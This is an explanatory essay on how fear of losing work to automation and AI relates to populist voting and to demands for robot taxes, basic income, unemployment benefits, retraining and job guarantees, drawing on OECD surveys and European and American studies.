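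The AfD did best in eastern Germany in 2025, winning more than 30% of the vote in each of the five states there, although industrial robots are more common in the car-making regions of the west and south. Huge numbers of easterners lost their jobs after reunification in 1990, long before most of the robots arrived, and many still feel that westerners look down on them. A table of four countries can't separate these influences, though a study of individuals may be able to.

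Bergh and Kärnä compared 26 European countries over nearly four decades and suggest that fear of job loss may contribute more to populism than inequality does. They argue that unemployment is less serious when workers can easily find another job, so a flexible labor market could dampen populism. By that reasoning, Danish flexicurity should limit populism better than German job protection, as long as other employers are hiring.

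### Does AI have the same effect?

The first studies of AI exposure and voting contradict each other. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses surveys and experiments in Western Europe, finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support the left or the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. They also wanted less redistribution. The explanation is that many exposed workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid.

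*How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* reaches the opposite conclusion for 26 European countries, finding that workers more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. It measures exposure by matching the abilities described in AI patents with the tasks in each occupation. Exposure seems to lead to radical-right support because exposed workers trusted politics less and blamed migrants for changes at work.

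Both results are early and could easily change. The second study's survey rounds ran from 2016 to May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, so its respondents can't have been reacting to the current kind of AI. Some had probably noticed older software, but the study may mainly describe how people in certain occupations already voted. Measures of AI exposure also differ. A patent about machine vision can make a warehouse worker look exposed, while a measure based on language tasks would pick out lawyers and accountants.

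The workers' education is another reason to expect a different reaction. People in occupations that demand more skill are less inclined to vote for the radical right, according to *Automation risks versus skill requirements*, which also uses the European Social Survey. They expect fewer money problems and are more positive about where society is heading. They might lose that optimism if layoffs became widespread. A marketing manager with a mortgage who has started to worry resembles the people in Im's study who were coping on their income, but has more to lose.

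In the United States, Brookings has mapped AI exposure by state. The swing states Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed, while Nevada ranks last. Brookings researchers warn against treating the map as a forecast of votes, citing work by Antoniades and colleagues, who found that places adopting AI gained jobs and educated residents, and that this helped the Democrats. The robot studies found the reverse because robots mostly removed work where they were installed. AI could follow either pattern, depending on whether a place is home to the companies that sell AI or to the call centers it replaces.

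The young people whom employers have stopped hiring may not turn to the radical right. In exit polls for Germany's 2025 election, about 21% of voters under 25 chose the AfD, close to its national result. About 25% chose the socialist Left party, nearly three times its national share.

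## What people who fear losing work to AI want from the state

Election results give little idea of which policies would satisfy worried workers, because people choose parties for many reasons. In *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State* (2026), the political scientist Juliana Chueri instead used Risks that Matter, a survey in which the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asks people what they worry about and want from their government. The 2024 round was the first with a separate question about losing work to AI.

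### Who expects AI to take their job

In November and December 2024 the OECD surveyed over 27,000 people aged 18 to 64 in 27 countries. It recruited them through online panels and phone calls, with quotas for gender, age, education, income and employment status, according to Thomas's *Socio-economic risks in a changing world*. The quotas make each country's sample resemble its population in those five respects, but people who take paid surveys may differ from the rest of the population in other ways.

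Respondents rated how likely it was that an AI tool like ChatGPT would take over their job, or their job opportunities, within five years. Chueri counted "likely" and "very likely" as fear of AI and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as no fear, and excluded people who couldn't choose. "Fear" is slightly too strong a word, since a translator who expects to be replaced and looks forward to retiring also counts. In the OECD (2024) questionnaire, only people in paid work or temporarily away from it were asked the question, so the results leave out graduates who never found a first job and people already out of work because of AI.

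About 35% of respondents feared losing work to AI, and the share was nearly the same at every level of education. Less educated people were somewhat more worried about earlier automation. In the OECD's 2020 survey, 38% of workers without a university-level education expected a robot, a program or AI to replace them, compared with 32% of those with one.

Fear varied much more between countries than between education groups. About 20% of workers were fearful in Austria and Estonia, and over 50% in Turkey and South Korea. Estonia spends far less on social programs than Austria, so generous benefits may not explain Austria's low figure. South Koreans were also unusually hopeful. Thomas reports that 75% of them expected technology to make their jobs safer, compared with 30% of Austrians. Part of the difference between countries may be how much change people expect, good or bad.

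The design of benefits may also matter. Funke's *Economic Insecurity in the Industry 4.0* combined three rounds of a survey with benefit rules in 15 countries. Where benefits are tied to past earnings, people felt less threatened by automation when benefits were higher. People in flat-rate systems were more worried, especially higher earners, even when their occupations were at fairly low risk. Britain's flat-rate benefit, which is tiny next to a high salary, fits this pattern. Denmark's benefit is tied to earnings, but its low maximum may make it less reassuring to office workers than its reputation suggests.

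### Robot taxes ahead of retraining

The OECD also asked people whether they supported various government responses to technological change, and told them to keep in mind the cost and how their family might benefit. Chueri estimated support among fearful workers and among other workers of the same age, sex, education, income and contract type.

| Policy | Fearful workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
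| Tax on robots and/or technology companies | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| More generous or accessible benefits, such as unemployment benefits | nearly half | nearly half, but slightly fewer |
| Retraining for people of working age | about 53% | over 60% |

The differences between the columns are more reliable than the levels, which depend on the typical person assumed in the model. In *Demanding social protection for growth and economic security*, the OECD's Valerie Frey reports that 74% of all respondents supported retraining, well above either of Chueri's figures.

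Robot taxes divide the two groups most, but the question also covered taxes on technology companies. Someone who resents the profits of large technology firms and doesn't want to slow automation could have said yes. In Britain, YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* found 47% in favor of a tax on AI and 20% against. Between 55% and 58% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters supported it, while Reform UK voters were split, 34% for and 31% against. A robot tax is therefore not an obvious way to win back voters who have moved to the radical right.

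Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were less keen on retraining than others, whatever their age or education. This is awkward for governments, because experts recommend training more than almost anything else. Chueri's explanation is that the benefits of a course come late, while the loss of a salary hurts at once. People who feel safe may support training for the sake of others. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the least enthusiastic age group, and AI seems to have reduced hiring of young people first. Many of them have only just left education, so they may not see another course as the answer.

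More than half of worried workers still supported training. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that American workers who feared automation were also more likely to plan to retrain. Workers can plan to learn a new trade and still doubt that a government program will help. In Britain, a King's College London survey found strong public support for government-backed retraining, according to Horton (2026) in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*.

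Americans seem about equally drawn to several responses. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 40% chose a tax on AI companies that would pay everyone a dividend, 37% chose free retraining, and 36% chose easier access to unemployment benefits, including for young people who can't find a job. These differences are too small to rank the three, given the poll's margin of error of about three points. Only 9% wanted the government to do nothing.

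### The same worries before ChatGPT

Chueri argues that fear of AI now leads people to want new kinds of protection, not just better versions of the old ones. Evidence from before ChatGPT makes it doubtful that AI started this shift.

Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, analyzed an OECD survey conducted in 24 countries in the fall of 2020. Workers who expected to lose their job to technology were more likely than others to want robot taxes, a basic income, shorter working hours and better benefits. High earners and university graduates usually oppose these policies, but those who felt at high risk supported them about as much as other high-risk workers did. If well-paid office workers come to fear losing their jobs to AI, some of them may start supporting benefits they used to oppose. The survey took place during the pandemic,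 though, when many people had unusual reasons to worry about their jobs.

An older study, *Social Investment, Redistribution or Basic Income?* (2021), found a weaker pattern. Busemeyer and Sahm used the 2016 European Social Survey, which covered 21 countries. They scored each worker's risk by occupation, using two published measures, rather than asking whether people felt at risk. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had judged whole occupations and put 47% of American jobs at high risk, while Arntz and colleagues had looked at the separate tasks within jobs and put 9% at high risk across 21 rich countries.

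A rise of one standard deviation in automation risk, using the task-based measure, was associated with 2.4 percentage points more support for reducing income differences. The same rise in income was associated with 9.8 points less support, and a comparable move to the political right with 17.5 points less. Automation risk thus had a fairly minor influence on support for redistribution.

Busemeyer and Sahm expected people at risk to favor training, but the same increase in risk lowered support for it by 4 points, though the result was not statistically significant when risk was measured for whole occupations. In their question, extra training would mean lower unemployment benefits, which people who expect to need those benefits have good reason to refuse. Chueri's respondents faced no such trade-off, and those who feared losing work were still less supportive of training, so the trade-off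 can't be the only reason.

The two studies differ on basic income. In 2016, occupational risk had no clear link with support for it, whereas Chueri's fearful workers were about 5 points more favorable than others. AI might have changed people's minds, but the questions were also different. The 2016 question described a tax-funded basic income that would replace many other benefits, while the OECD question mentioned neither taxes nor replacing benefits. An occupation's risk score, which most people have never seen, also differs from a person's own expectation.

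Chueri has only one round of data, so she doesn't claim that AI caused the preferences she found. Those preferences could also shape views of AI, if people who already distrust big companies are quicker to expect the worst from it. Golin and Rauh offer better evidence on cause. They told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed how much tax and government support the workers wanted. Experiments reported in AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) found that seeing AI as a replacement for workers also lowered political engagement.

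### What generous welfare states leave unsettled

Chueri next tested whether fearful people want different things in countries that already spend a lot on social programs. Her model lets the effect of fear vary with public social spending as a share of GDP. If existing programs satisfy the demand for protection, fear should raise support for new programs less in countries that spend more.

Fearful workers asked for less in unemployment benefits and basic income in countries that spent more. The pattern was weaker for retraining, and fearful workers supported robot taxes at about the same rate whatever their country spent.

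One possible explanation is that benefits ease worry about income but not about losing the job itself. A marketing manager in Copenhagen may see no need for higher benefits but still want the state to stop companies from replacing her, or at least make them pay for it. This fits Gingrich's argument that losing money and losing status affect voters differently. Another explanation is that hardly any country taxes robots, so that demand is still unmet almost everywhere. People may also like a tax they expect someone else to pay. Chueri's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

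Busemeyer and Sahm found something similar for basic income. Workers at risk favored it more than other workers did in countries with low social spending, and less in countries with high spending. They also wanted more redistribution than other workers where spending was low, but did not differ from them where it was high.

*Dealing with Technological Change* (Busemeyer and Tober, 2023) uses a 2020 survey in which respondents divided 100 points among five policies, so giving more to one meant giving less to another. Compared with the least fearful respondents, the most fearful gave about 3 points more to unemployment benefits and similar support, only about 1 point more to a basic income, and less to education and retraining. Basic income did better in Chueri's data, where respondents could support it without giving up anything else.

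Busemeyer and Tober also compared countries by how much income a person keeps after a year or two of unemployment. Among the least fearful people, they predicted that support for benefits would be about 4 points higher under Turkey's rules, the least generous in the sample, than under Denmark's, the most generous. Among the most fearful, the gap disappeared. This suggests that generous benefits reduce demand for more only among people with little fear of losing work.

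Busemeyer and Tober's measure of generosity suits job loss better than Chueri's, which is total social spending. That total includes pensions and health care, so a country with many retirees looks generous even if it pays the unemployed little. The two findings can still both be true, because Chueri measured support for a policy and Busemeyer and Tober measured which policies people put first. A Dane worried about losing work may see little reason to raise unemployment benefits and still rank them above training when money is short.

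Frey reports that 72% of respondents wanted their government to do more for their economic security, ranging from 90% in Chile to 53% in Denmark. Schools and employers may also influence these demands. Haslberger, Emmenegger and Durazzi found that automation risk was less strongly linked to demand for compensation in countries with strong dual vocational training, which combines school with paid work at a firm. They suggest that recognized certificates and early workplace experience are among the reasons. The reassurance this training offers depends on firms continuing to take on trainees.

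### Protecting jobs or loosening the tie between work and income

Chueri argues more broadly that AI opens a conflict over whether paid work should remain the main way people get an income. One side wants to preserve work by slowing automation, taxing it or guaranteeing jobs. The other wants to make people less dependent on having a job, through a basic income or unemployment benefits with fewer conditions, which would take decommodification further than most welfare states have.

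Workers' policy preferences differ most clearly according to their views of people who claim benefits. Workers who agreed that many people receive benefits without deserving them were more likely to support robot taxes and retraining, and less likely to support a basic income or better unemployment benefits. Lower earners were more favorable to a basic income and better unemployment benefits, while higher earners were more favorable to retraining. Support for robot taxes did not clearly vary with income, but women were less likely than men to support them.

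People who thought the government should do more for economic security favored all four policies. Their odds of supporting unemployment benefits were 2.5 times as high as other people's, which would raise 50% support to about 71%.

The two sides overlap heavily, however. If 60% of fearful workers want a robot tax and 55% want a basic income, at least 15% must want both, and the real share is probably much larger. Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues found that people who supported robot taxes in 2020 also tended to support a basic income, shorter hours and better benefits, while support for education, retraining and digital infrastructure formed a separate group. The main division then was between protecting people from technological change and preparing them for it. The conflict Chueri describes would divide the people who want protection, and she expects that division to grow. Her data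 show that the attitudes for such a split exist, but they don't show that parties have begun to compete over it.

If they do, distrust of claimants could decide which policies last. Given how radical-right parties talk about claimants, a government that responded to AI layoffs with unconditional cash might anger some of the voters it hoped to calm, while a job guarantee would be easier to defend to them.

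The OECD didn't ask about guaranteed jobs, but American surveys suggest they are popular. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that Americans prefer a job guarantee to a basic income as a response to job loss because they value work. In Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026), 65% of respondents favored a federal guarantee paid for by a 5% tax increase on people earning over $200,000 a year. Support rose to 75% when the tax applied only to incomes above $1 million.
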